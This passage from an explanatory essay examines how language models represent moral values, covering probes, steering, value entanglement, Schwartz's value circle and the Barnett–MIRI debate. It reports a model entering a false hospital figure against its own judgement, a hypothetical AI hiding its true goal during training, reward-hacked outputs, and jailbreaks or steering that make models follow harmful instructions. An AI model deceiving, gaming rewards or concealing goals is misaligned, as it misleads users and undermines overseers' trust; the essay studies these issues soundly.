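The clinical models made errors despite near-perfect internal representations, which suggests that a probe can find information the model does not use. Changing the activations tests whether the model uses the information better than reading them does. When Yu and colleagues added their directions to the activations, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. So these directions can affect a model's answers about morality. But this doesn't establish that the model relies on them when nobody interferes. To test that, a researcher would have to ablate a direction and see whether the model's moral judgements got worse.

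A direction can also affect moral answers without being specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may complete with "justified" or "wrong". In all 14 models studied, copying the output of certain attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) from one version of a sentence into another could shift such answers. These heads might respond to moral content, but they might equally respond to anything people should or shouldn't do, including rude remarks and risky shortcuts, or merely to a cue word. Probe results are ambiguous in the same way, and a probe may even fail to distinguish moral value from grammatical or economic value, a possibility that *Value Entanglement* (2026) examines.

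Moral probes may also be detecting emotional charge. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on base models for each of six moral concerns. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral sentences must share something that accounts for the difference. It could be morality, or it could be that betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than the neutral events in the contrasting sentences. The study does not rule out the second explanation.

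Probes can be equally accurate on two models even when the information they read is easier to disrupt in one of them. Reblitz-Richardson took an early copy of OLMo-2 1B and fine-tuned it separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writing by Darwin as a non-moral comparison. Probes were 74% or 75% accurate on all three versions. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations until the probes failed. After a correction for the size of the activations, the probes failed at a noise level of 1.37 on the version trained on declarations, and at 1.75 and 1.87 on the other two. The gap between declarations and fables was only just statistically distinguishable from zero, so this is tentative evidence that training on repeated moral declarations makes a model's moral distinctions more fragile, and clearer evidence that accuracy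 alone can miss such a difference.

Even a probe that tracks morality perfectly would not show what the model will do. A direction for "people call this bad" represents knowledge of human values, whereas a direction for "the model avoids this" would have to predict the model's own choices. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in post-trained models, which shows that recognising harm can be separate from avoiding it. They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the internal judgement that the request is harmful.

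Moral judgement more broadly is also separate from refusal in the post-trained OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.10 between the direction that separates refusing from complying and the one that separates disapproving from approving moral judgements. Unrelated directions at that point in the model would often be at least as similar. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the measure of moral judgement by only 0.02. The separation may be less complete in other models, since refusals in Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on a wider range of moral content.

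A model's choices can even contradict a judgement it states. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave the post-trained OLMo-3 7B a story about Dana, a hospital administrator who has to enter the average wait for emergency patients. The true average is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and Dana's job depends on that bonus. When asked which option Dana should choose, the model consistently favoured entering the true figure. But when told that it was Dana and had to choose immediately, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong, though three of the five post-trained models tested showed no detectable gap between judgement and choice. A probe that correctly classified the false entry as dishonest would not have shown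 that the model was going to make it.

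## How far different values overlap inside the model

Removing one value's direction may also change how the model represents other values. In the two-dimensional example, kindness had the direction v = (1, 0), and a text with activation (2, 3) scored 2 for kindness. Suppose honesty has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The same text then scores 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6 for honesty. Ablating the kindness direction changes the activation to (0, 3), and the honesty score drops to 2.4, although the text is as honest as before.

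In general, ablating v changes the score along w by

−(h · v)(v · w)

The first factor is the text's kindness score, and the second is the cosine similarity of the two directions. Here the honesty score changes by −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. If the directions were at right angles, v · w would be 0 and the honesty score would stay the same. Steering has a similar side effect. Adding 3v raises the honesty score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

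Researchers call this kind of overlap entanglement. Some of it is unavoidable because models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so they cannot keep every pair of directions at right angles. But scores for kindness and honesty can also rise and fall together because kind acts and honest acts often appear together in the texts. To test whether a model entangles two values, researchers need texts in which the values vary independently.

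### Moral value leaks into grammar and price

*Value Entanglement* reports an experiment with such texts. The researchers started with 17 actions, ranging from an attack on a crowded venue to donating a kidney. For the first set of 68 sentences, they wrote each action in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". For the second set, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at four price levels. In the kidney example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

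One group of 67 native English speakers rated the morality of the first set from −10 to 10, and another group of 67 rated its grammar. Across the whole set, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05. For example, the most garbled kidney sentence scored −7.00 for grammar but 8.66 for morality, compared with 9.05 for the correct version. In the second set, the correlation between moral ratings and retail prices was also 0.05.

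The post-trained Qwen2.5 7B did not keep different values separate. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with its grammar ratings and 0.73 with its price ratings. It gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. A sentence about spending retirement money on clean water got a grammar rating of 9.29, even though the version printed in the paper contains a small error.

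Morality affected the model's grammar and price ratings, but not the other way around. The model's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and almost none with grammar or price. The angle between two directions v and w cannot explain this alone, because v · w is the same as w · v. But the effect of v on w also depends on how strongly the texts score along v. The texts here range from mass murder to self-sacrifice, while price appears only in a passing mention of a watch. A modest overlap could therefore let morality dominate the price ratings without price having much effect on the moral ratings. This explanation works less well for grammar, since people's grammar ratings varied nearly as widely as their moral ratings.

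The effect also varied greatly between models:

| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
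| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The numbers are correlations. The grammar column uses people's moral ratings, which is why Qwen's figure differs slightly from the 0.46 above.

The full results don't show a clear split between open and closed models, although the paper describes the confusion as largely a problem of open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-3.5 is strongly affected despite being closed, and the open model GPT-OSS 20B is barely affected. Size doesn't explain the differences either. The strength of a model's grammar effect had a correlation of only 0.03 with its number of parameters and −0.05 with the number of dimensions in its activations, so a shortage of dimensions is probably not the main cause.

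Many of the models that mixed price with morality were also bad at judging prices, so they may have used the tone of the scene to rate a watch when they couldn't estimate its price. But poor price judgment isn't enough to produce the effect. GPT-4o mini's price ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with real prices, but they had no correlation with morality.

Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 when the researchers controlled for how unusual the sentences were. They did this by selecting versions of the sentences that had similar perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, at every level of grammatical error. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be correlated mainly because immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual.

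### Overlap in the activations

The researchers also looked for the confusion in the activations. They computed a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and a price direction from expensive and cheap objects. They then scored the test sentences along all three directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar scores peaked at 0.75 in layer 21.

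The results for price are harder to interpret because the correlation between moral and price scores changed from 0.37 in layer 9 to −0.80 in layer 17. At layer 17, in the middle of the model, more virtuous scenes tended to score as cheaper, although the model's final answers rated them as more expensive. The overlap at a single layer is therefore a poor guide to the model's answers.

Conversely, a model could give sensible answers while its activations still mix the two kinds of value. The researchers could not inspect the activations of closed models, so they tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large instead. Its grammar scores correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. The researchers suggest that closed models may contain a similar overlap, but an embedding model gives only indirect evidence.

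To test whether the overlap causes the mistakes, the researchers changed the moral component of Qwen2.5 7B's activations while the model rated prices. At the most effective layer, the correlation between the model's ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved when they made this change in the middle layers. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

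The paper calls this a repair by ablation, but the researchers flipped the direction because ordinary ablation had not given reliable results in their checks. In the two-dimensional example, the honesty score is 2.4 without any contribution from kindness. The overlap raises it to 3.6, and the flip lowers it to 1.2, which is too low by the same amount that 3.6 was too high. If the flip had worked as this simple geometry predicts, it would have given virtuous scenes too low a value.

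The improvement suggests that the flip reversed only part of the model's moral information. The model may store the rest along other directions, or later layers may recompute it, so that the reversed part cancels some of what remains. The model's moral ratings fit this explanation, because their correlation with people's judgements fell only from 0.92 to 0.68, whereas a complete reversal should have made it negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moral information interferes with price ratings, but it doesn't show that anyone can remove the interference cleanly. The flip also weakened the model's moral judgement, which makes it a poor method for a developer who wants to keep the model's value knowledge.

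The base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had the overlap, so post-training is not needed to produce it. In Qwen's middle layers, the base and post-trained versions were statistically indistinguishable. But in Mistral, the correlation between moral and grammar scores differed by 1.07 between the two versions at the layer compared. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so a gap that large means the correlation was positive in one version and negative in the other.

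The researchers suspect the overlap begins with pretraining text, which uses words like "good" to describe deeds, sentences and meals. They also suggest the overlap could help explain emergent misalignment. If different kinds of badness are already close together in the activations, training a model on one kind may also strengthen the others. They have not yet tested this idea.

### Schwartz's circle of values

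Morality has nothing to do with grammar or the price of a watch, so any overlap between them in the model is a flaw. But many human values are related. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, achievement is next to power, and people who value achievement are more likely to value power too. Concern for everyone's welfare is opposite power.

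Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether a model's value directions reproduce this circle. They used a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter route, their expected similarity is

T = cos(k × 18°)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They compared these predictions with the model as follows.

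1. For each value, they sampled 200 questions with two answers each, one that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it.
2. They computed a direction for each value from these answers, subtracted the average of all 20 directions and scaled the result to length 1.
3. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of directions. The resulting similarity matrix has 20 rows and 20 columns and covers 190 different pairs.
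4. They ranked the pairs by similarity and compared this ranking with the one that the circle predicts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly.

The second step removes whatever all the directions have in common, so the matrix shows how the values are arranged relative to one another, but not how much they overlap in total. After the subtraction, the directions add up to zero, so some of the similarities must be negative whether or not the values conflict. The useful evidence is therefore which pairs are negative, not that negative numbers appear.

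The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the directions | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, after splitting activations into more specific features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimisation on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

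The best correlation, 0.51, shows a clear but loose resemblance to the circle. Some of this resemblance may come from the examples, because most of them are arguments that people had labelled with several values, and two values that share many arguments will tend to have similar directions. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell but remained statistically significant.

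The directions optimised on behaviour hardly resembled the circle. To find one, a program adjusts a direction to make the model more likely to give answers that express the chosen value. This worked fairly well. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, these directions raised the share of such answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for directions based on differences between activations. So a direction can make a model express a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. The measured overlap between two values therefore depends on how the researcher finds their directions.

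The choice of direction matters for side effects too. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how its answers changed on the other 19. They then corrected for some directions having stronger effects overall and some values being easier to shift. Steering towards one value tended to favour its neighbours over its opposites when the directions were based on differences between activations, but there was almost no such pattern with the optimised directions. Because of the correction, the first result shows only that opposing values did worse than average, not that their scores fell. Still, a developer who steers a model away from dominance might reasonably expect some shift towards caring.

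### What the drop after post-training can mean

The rank correlations fell after post-training for every method, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training disturbs the arrangement of values. Some of the measured directions must have moved relative to others, because rotating them all together would not change the angles between them.

But this drop doesn't show that post-training reduced the model's knowledge of values. The examples may produce less precise directions in a model trained to write as an assistant. Post-training may also reduce the conflict between values that people often have to trade off. For instance, developers want an assistant to be both frank and polite, and training on both could make the two less opposed in the model than in people. A departure from the human pattern could then be part of what the developers intended. The drop also isn't direct evidence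 about which values the model holds.

The size of the disturbance depends on the measure as well. The researchers also compared the average similarity of closely related values with that of values from opposing groups. With the best method, the gap between these averages hardly changed, from 0.395 in the base model to 0.393 after post-training, which suggests that the broad opposition survived while the finer order became less clear. But with the plain difference between average activations, the gap shrank from 0.388 to 0.260. The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of only one model, so the drop may not be typical.

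### Training a model towards one value

Related values can also change together when developers train a model. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B to match each of 154 profiles of Schwartz's ten basic values. Fourteen extreme profiles gave the highest importance to a single value or a group of related values and the lowest to the rest. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey. Each model first learned to write arguments that fit its profile about social issues, and then to state how far it agreed with statements about values.

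The researchers gave the models 3,000 openings that tend to draw out offensive text. The value-trained models had an average toxicity rate of 30.9%, compared with 17.0% for the original model. Models trained on other material had much lower rates than the value-trained models. The rate was about 5% after training on grammar correction, 5% to 6% after general instructions and 17.6% after dialogue summaries.

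Toxic training text was not the reason, since an automatic classifier gave only five of the more than 8,000 arguments a toxicity score above 50%, and none above 70%. But none of the comparison models learned to argue about social issues, so the arguments could have had an effect apart from the values they expressed. A model trained on the same arguments without a value profile would have been a better comparison.

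A second test measured bias by asking models to continue sentences about people described in unflattering terms. The value-trained models wrote negative continuations 18.5% of the time, versus 7.6% for the original model. The model trained on dialogue summaries reached 22.4%, so the increase was not specific to training on values.

The kind of harm also depended on the value. Choi and colleagues gave the models 1,030 harmful requests and questions and compared their answers across the 154 profiles. Models with more emphasis on power produced more hate speech and discrimination, but less content involving terrorism, violence, physical harm or invasions of privacy. The researchers point out that many of the training examples labelled with power are arguments for preventing violence, which may explain part of this pattern.

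More surprisingly, emphasis on universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for all people, was associated with more deceptive content. This should make us cautious about explaining each result through human psychology. The study compared ten values with 25 categories of harm, and about a dozen of those 250 comparisons would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance.

The researchers then told models to disregard a value that had been associated with a particular harm. For sexual content, they selected 11 models trained towards self-direction, which means valuing independence. Telling these models to disregard self-direction lowered their average harmfulness score from 4.10 to 2.45, while telling them to be safe lowered it to 2.87. This supports a link between the value and the harm, but the researchers didn't test an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so a general increase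 in caution could also explain some of the improvement. The study also measured only outputs, so it doesn't show whether overlapping directions inside the models were responsible.

### When overlap is a fault

Some overlap between values is a mistake, and some is part of what the values mean. For example, a model that rates a watch lower because it appears in a scene with a crime is mixing two things that people easily keep apart. If a developer could separate them, the model would lose nothing useful.

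We define kindness and cruelty partly against each other. Being kind involves wanting others to do well, and being cruel involves wanting them to suffer. The direction v represented both, so if a developer ablated it to remove cruelty, the model could no longer use it to tell the swindler's contempt from the detective's sympathy for the widow. With such a pair, the developer should keep the model's ability to distinguish the two values and change which one it acts on.

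The link between power and hate speech is useful as knowledge of human values, but a developer would not want it to shape the model's own behaviour. Psychological studies that Choi and colleagues cite found that people who value power are more prone to interpersonal violence, so a model needs to know about this link to predict what people do. Still, a person can value power, for example by wanting to run a company, without feeling contempt for any group.

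Comparing models with people helps find confusions such as the one between morality and price, because people's ratings show that the two can be kept apart. But the comparison cannot reveal faults that people share. Word embeddings that reproduced racial prejudice, for example, matched a human pattern. Schwartz's circle also only describes which values people tend to hold together, so it cannot show which ones they should. Deciding whether such an overlap is a fault requires judging the human pattern itself.

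## From knowing a value to acting on it

Even a model that kept its knowledge of human values separate from its undesirable values could use that knowledge well or badly. A swindler who knows what a widow cares about can use it to comfort her or to rob her. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a dispute about how much it helps that language models have this knowledge. His opponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

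### Barnett's argument

Yudkowsky once used a story about a genie to illustrate how hard it is to tell a machine what we want. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The genie grants the wish by throwing her out. You also wanted her to be safe, but the wish didn't include that. In a 2017 talk, Soares made a similar point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey has only told it to fill a cauldron.

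Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look easier:

1. MIRI's writers said it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes as people would, because people value many things that no short formula captures.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. It also generally does what users mean, even when their literal words say something else.
3. Developers can ask it for these judgements and read the answers, so they could use it as the function.
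4. Specifying human values has therefore turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers suggested, and they should be more optimistic about making AI safe.

The third premise depends on the distinction between merely understanding human values and providing a function that people can query. A system that only understands human values might lie about them or say nothing, so nobody could use it to rate outcomes. The swindler understands the widow's values, but she can't rely on him for financial advice. Barnett claims that GPT-4 gives usable answers.

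The second premise is most secure in cases like the burning building, where nearly everyone agrees. We can infer less from it when people disagree, for example about whether the smoker is making a mistake.

### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a highly capable AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the AI's preferences, so that it would act on them. In his view, the genie story was about how much information those preferences would have to contain. If human values were as simple as a single yes or no, even an unreliable method of shaping preferences might get them right. Because they are complex, the method has to transfer a lot of information without serious errors.

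MIRI's side also argued that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about psychology or economics will make bad predictions, and training can correct those beliefs. But an AI that doesn't care about people can predict them just as well as one that does, so improving its predictions doesn't improve its preferences.

A critic in the discussion objected that developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise cruel answers as well as false ones, and that further training can refine what the model learns. For example, a model might first learn not to lie, then learn that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer.

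The response was an example in which developers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible, but the AI wants to calculate digits of pi. If the AI believes that making diamonds in training will help it calculate digits later, it will behave in training exactly as the developers hope. Rewards based on its behaviour therefore cannot distinguish it from an AI that wants to make diamonds. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behaviour is consistent with opposite values.

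The diamond example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good preferences, but not that training is likely to produce an AI with such a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues, for instance, think post-training mainly selects among characters the model has already learned to imitate, and few of those care only about pi.

The two sides also disagreed about whether an accurate description of human values makes those values easier to build into an AI. A developer can now write a short goal, such as "do what GPT-4 says is good". A defender of MIRI's view compared this to telling an AI to phone a random stranger and ask what is good, which is also a short goal, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Critics answered that a stranger would lack context and respond too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge.

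Another participant pointed out that a better model of the world makes both good and bad goals easier to specify. A language model that can write a detective can also write a swindler, so its behaviour depends on which of them training is more likely to select. I think this is the most useful point in the exchange, because it explains why more knowledge of values could help without making good behaviour the default.

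### What each side concedes

Barnett accepts that GPT-4's answers don't make any system care about human values, and that the problem of specifying those values is not completely solved. He also agrees that MIRI never claimed advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

MIRI's side concedes that it didn't expect language models to become this capable so early. Yudkowsky says this is why MIRI's older explanations didn't stress that a capable AI would easily predict human judgements. Bensinger says MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of what goals an AI actually acquires in training.

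Much of the remaining disagreement is about what MIRI's writers used to believe, but the two sides also disagree about what developers should want an AI to value. Yudkowsky's side would rather give it goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world. They argue that ordinary human life offers few examples of these goals, so a model won't learn them from human text the way it learns kindness. A critic replied that the training text does include what people have written about these ideas. A model would learn the concepts from that writing, but this alone wouldn't make it accept correction.

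### How accurate the function has to be

Barnett considered the objection that human-level moral judgement isn't accurate enough to be safe. He thought it unreasonable to require better judgement than that, and stricter than the standard implied by stories like the one about the genie, which seem to require only an ordinary person's judgement.

How accurate a rating function needs to be depends on how hard a system searches for a high rating. Suppose a function rates 100,000 plans and badly overrates ten of them. A plan picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten. But a system that searches for the highest rating may well choose one, because their inflated ratings put them near the top.

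In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one version, the researchers scored the continuations with a program that rates the sentiment of reviews. Without a constraint to keep it close to natural language, the model continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program had presumably learned that such words are common in happy reviews, but people wouldn't call the result a happy continuation.

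Human ratings can also differ from what developers want. In the same study, researchers trained a model on people's choices of the best of several summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. Yet the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Copied sentences made up 98% of its sentences for news and 71% for Reddit. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because that was quick and easy. These models are very weak by current standards, so we can learn little about GPT-4 from their particular mistakes. But the argument about searching applies to whatever mistakes a better function still makes.

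A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, suggests that safety may require less accuracy than this. It argues that the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, and that these concern actions more than long-term outcomes. Such motivations needn't closely resemble human ones. Similarly, a client's savings are safe with an adviser who would never steal, even if the two share few other values. The essay says that this does not answer every standard concern. The AI would still have to refuse in every dangerous situation it actually meets, but it wouldn't need a perfect account of what makes the future good.

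### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also describes an accident in which accurate knowledge of people's preferences made a model worse. Raters read a book excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model that predicted the raters' choices.

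They also penalised the language model for moving too far from its original probabilities, so that it would keep writing natural English. With this penalty, the best possible probabilities are given by

new probability ∝ ρ × e^(r/β)

Here ρ is the original probability of a continuation, r is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

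A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Together, the two errors made the model seek low rewards while staying close to natural language, which replaces r with −r in the formula. An invented example with β = 1 shows the effect:

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Trained as intended | With the bug |
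|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 30% | 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 31% |
| Offensive | 1% | −5 | Less than 0.01% | 67% |

The more strongly the raters disliked a continuation, the more the faulty training favoured it. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota production line.

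This accident supports MIRI's claim that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. The reward model had learned raters' preferences accurately enough that, with the bug, it reliably guided the language model to offensive text that raters would strongly dislike.

The separation was unusually clean, though, because the researchers used separate networks for the reward model and the language model. A programmer could reverse the connection between them by changing a sign. A chatbot that has learned both moral knowledge and habits of behaviour in one network may have no such simple connection, so we can't infer from the accident how easily its behaviour could reverse.

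### Values expressed with and without instruction

During the dispute, one participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Its answers alone can't settle this, since a model can express a value it holds or one that someone has told it to express. Han and colleagues looked at model activations for a difference between these two cases.

The researchers collected 26,334 questions related to values from real conversations with chatbots. They had models answer the questions both without any instruction about values and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as achievement or security. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer expressed the value. Using these labels, the researchers computed an intrinsic direction for each value from the answers given without the instruction, and a prompted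 direction from those given with it, each as a difference between averages.

The intrinsic direction comes closer to measuring a value the model holds, but it's imperfect because many of the questions already involved that value. For example, a model may write about success because someone asked how to get promoted.

The researchers split each direction into a part it shares with the other and a part unique to it. Suppose the intrinsic direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the prompted direction is (0.8, −0.6). Their first numbers are the same and their second numbers have opposite signs, so the shared axis is (1, 0), the intrinsic-unique axis is (0, 1) and the prompted-unique axis is (0, −1).

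The shared part appears to contain much of a value's meaning. Strengthening individual network units that contribute to the shared part often made the model express a value more than strengthening units that contribute to the unique parts. Some of the shared units for security responded to institutional risk and safety. The shared axes for the ten values also roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the unique axes did not. So a model told to value security uses some of the same internal mechanisms as when it expresses security unprompted.

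The researchers next steered Qwen2.5 7B along each direction and measured how much the model's endorsement of the value changed. They also removed from each direction its component along the other and tested what was left. The figures below are averages over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Change on a six-point questionnaire | Change in free answers scored from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
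| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction had a larger effect and kept most of it after the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions. They conclude that prompted directions contain extra information that makes them better for steering. But in free answers the two directions performed almost equally, and each lost about half its effect once the overlap was removed. Part of the prompted direction's advantage may therefore be specific to questionnaires. The researchers also used this type of questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of steering, so the first column probably shows the method's best results.

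Steering with the intrinsic direction led to more varied writing. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the answers was slightly higher with the intrinsic direction (36.2%) than with the prompted one (34.2%). With the overlap between the two directions removed, the shares were 40.2% and 20.3%. When steered towards achievement, the model often used words like "work" and "project" with the intrinsic direction, but "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. Some intrinsic-unique units also responded to descriptions of effort and setbacks that never named achievement.

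The part unique to the prompted direction seems to relate more to following instructions than to any particular value. The researchers subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, although the values are very different. Steering along their average made models more likely to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones they would otherwise have refused. It also helped them follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but did little for strict formatting rules that the models already seemed unable to follow.

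A model that argues for power on request may be showing obedience as well as knowledge of what power means. A researcher who extracts a direction for power from such answers will capture some of both. If she then uses that direction to test whether the model values power, she may mistake obedience for a desire for power.

### Judging cases and making decisions

Models also have to recognise a value in situations that never mention it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how abstract descriptions of values relate to concrete cases and decisions in six open models. They chose ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, and trained a probe for each on short explanations of abstract statements, in which GPT-4o had scored every word for its relevance to the value.

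The probes also worked on stories and on reasoning about decisions. One story about curiosity, for example, describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. For both kinds of text, probes generally scored higher on examples of their own value than on examples of other values. So the models represented something common to an abstract account of curiosity and a story about curious children.

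The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions in three tasks:

- **Abstract passages:** The model judged whether a general description related to a value. Steering had no significant effect.
- **Concrete events:** The model judged whether a story related to a value. Steering towards the value made it more likely to say yes, and steering away made it less likely.
- **Decisions:** The model chose between two actions, such as searching for treasure or returning home safely. Steering towards a value made it more likely to choose the action that fits it.

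Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors that steering cannot easily move. If so, developers could change what a model does without changing what it understands a value to mean. But the researchers also recognise a simpler explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages. In the other two tasks, they had removed the cases with the most one-sided answers.

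A model's certainty can hide the effect of steering because equal changes in its internal scores don't produce equal changes in probability. If a model is choosing between yes and no, and z is the difference between their scores, the probability of yes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Raising z by 1 increases a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. Steering could therefore change z by the same amount on all three tasks and still barely change the probabilities for the abstract passages. About half of these passages were written to be relevant and half to be irrelevant, so the average would also be about 50% if the model kept classifying them correctly. A better test would use abstract passages the model is unsure about, or compare the changes in z.

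The abstract task is also too narrow to show that a model's whole account of a value stayed the same. A model can recognise that a passage is about equality without explaining what equality demands or why it might conflict with freedom. The experiment is stronger evidence that a value direction can affect decisions. But the same kind of steering also changed which events the model classified as relevant to the value, which poses a problem for developers. A model steered away from cruelty may become gentler but also worse at recognising cruelty in borderline cases.

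### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Zhao and colleagues found a separation between harmfulness and refusal, which is better evidence that a model's judgement can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Even harmless requests that a model wrongly refused tended to group with other harmless ones, so an overcautious model hasn't necessarily mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one.

The harmfulness directions also varied more between types of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that following instructions shares a component across very different values. In both studies, part of what determines whether a model complies is more general than its fairly specific representation of the subject. Changing that general part could therefore affect many kinds of behaviour at once, even if the model judged each request much as before.

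A developer can use a model's judgement of harmfulness even when the model fails to act on it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for unsafe requests from the models' own representations of harmfulness. Across several kinds of jailbreak, it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. This approach is close to what Barnett had in mind, except that the developer reads the judgement from the activations instead of asking the model for it.

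### Which tests of separation these results address

Barnett's argument is mainly about the READABLE test, where the evidence supports him. Zhang and colleagues add to Zhao and colleagues' evidence with probes that detected values in stories that didn't name them. But those probes measured whether a value was relevant, not whether the model approved of it. Given Han and colleagues' results, a developer should avoid relying only on prompted answers, because these also reflect obedience.

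The results on ADJUSTABLE are mixed. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning left the judgement of harm largely intact but made behaviour worse. Zhang and colleagues' steering changed decisions in both directions, but it also changed judgements of concrete events. The result may depend on whether a developer changes the general tendency to comply or the representation of a particular value.

None of these experiments tested whether a value could be removed. Han and colleagues found that intrinsic and prompted expression share some parts of the model, so deleting what a model uses to express contempt unprompted might also weaken its ability to write a contemptuous swindler on request. If a developer left the shared parts in place, an instruction might still bring the contempt back.

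On DURABLE, Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning shows only that a model's knowledge of harm can remain after it stops refusing. MIRI is concerned with whether good behaviour would last in a far more capable system that searches hard for ways to achieve its goals. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters that mostly answer one question at a time can't settle that.

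## Why values come in bundles: the characters a model learns to imitate

Vaugrante and colleagues found that training models on false trivia made them broadly harmful. Overlapping value directions may explain part of this effect. Marks and colleagues suggest that it also occurs because a model learns values as parts of whole characters. A swindler in a novel is usually greedy, dishonest and contemptuous, so training that makes a model resemble him in one respect may make it resemble him in the others.

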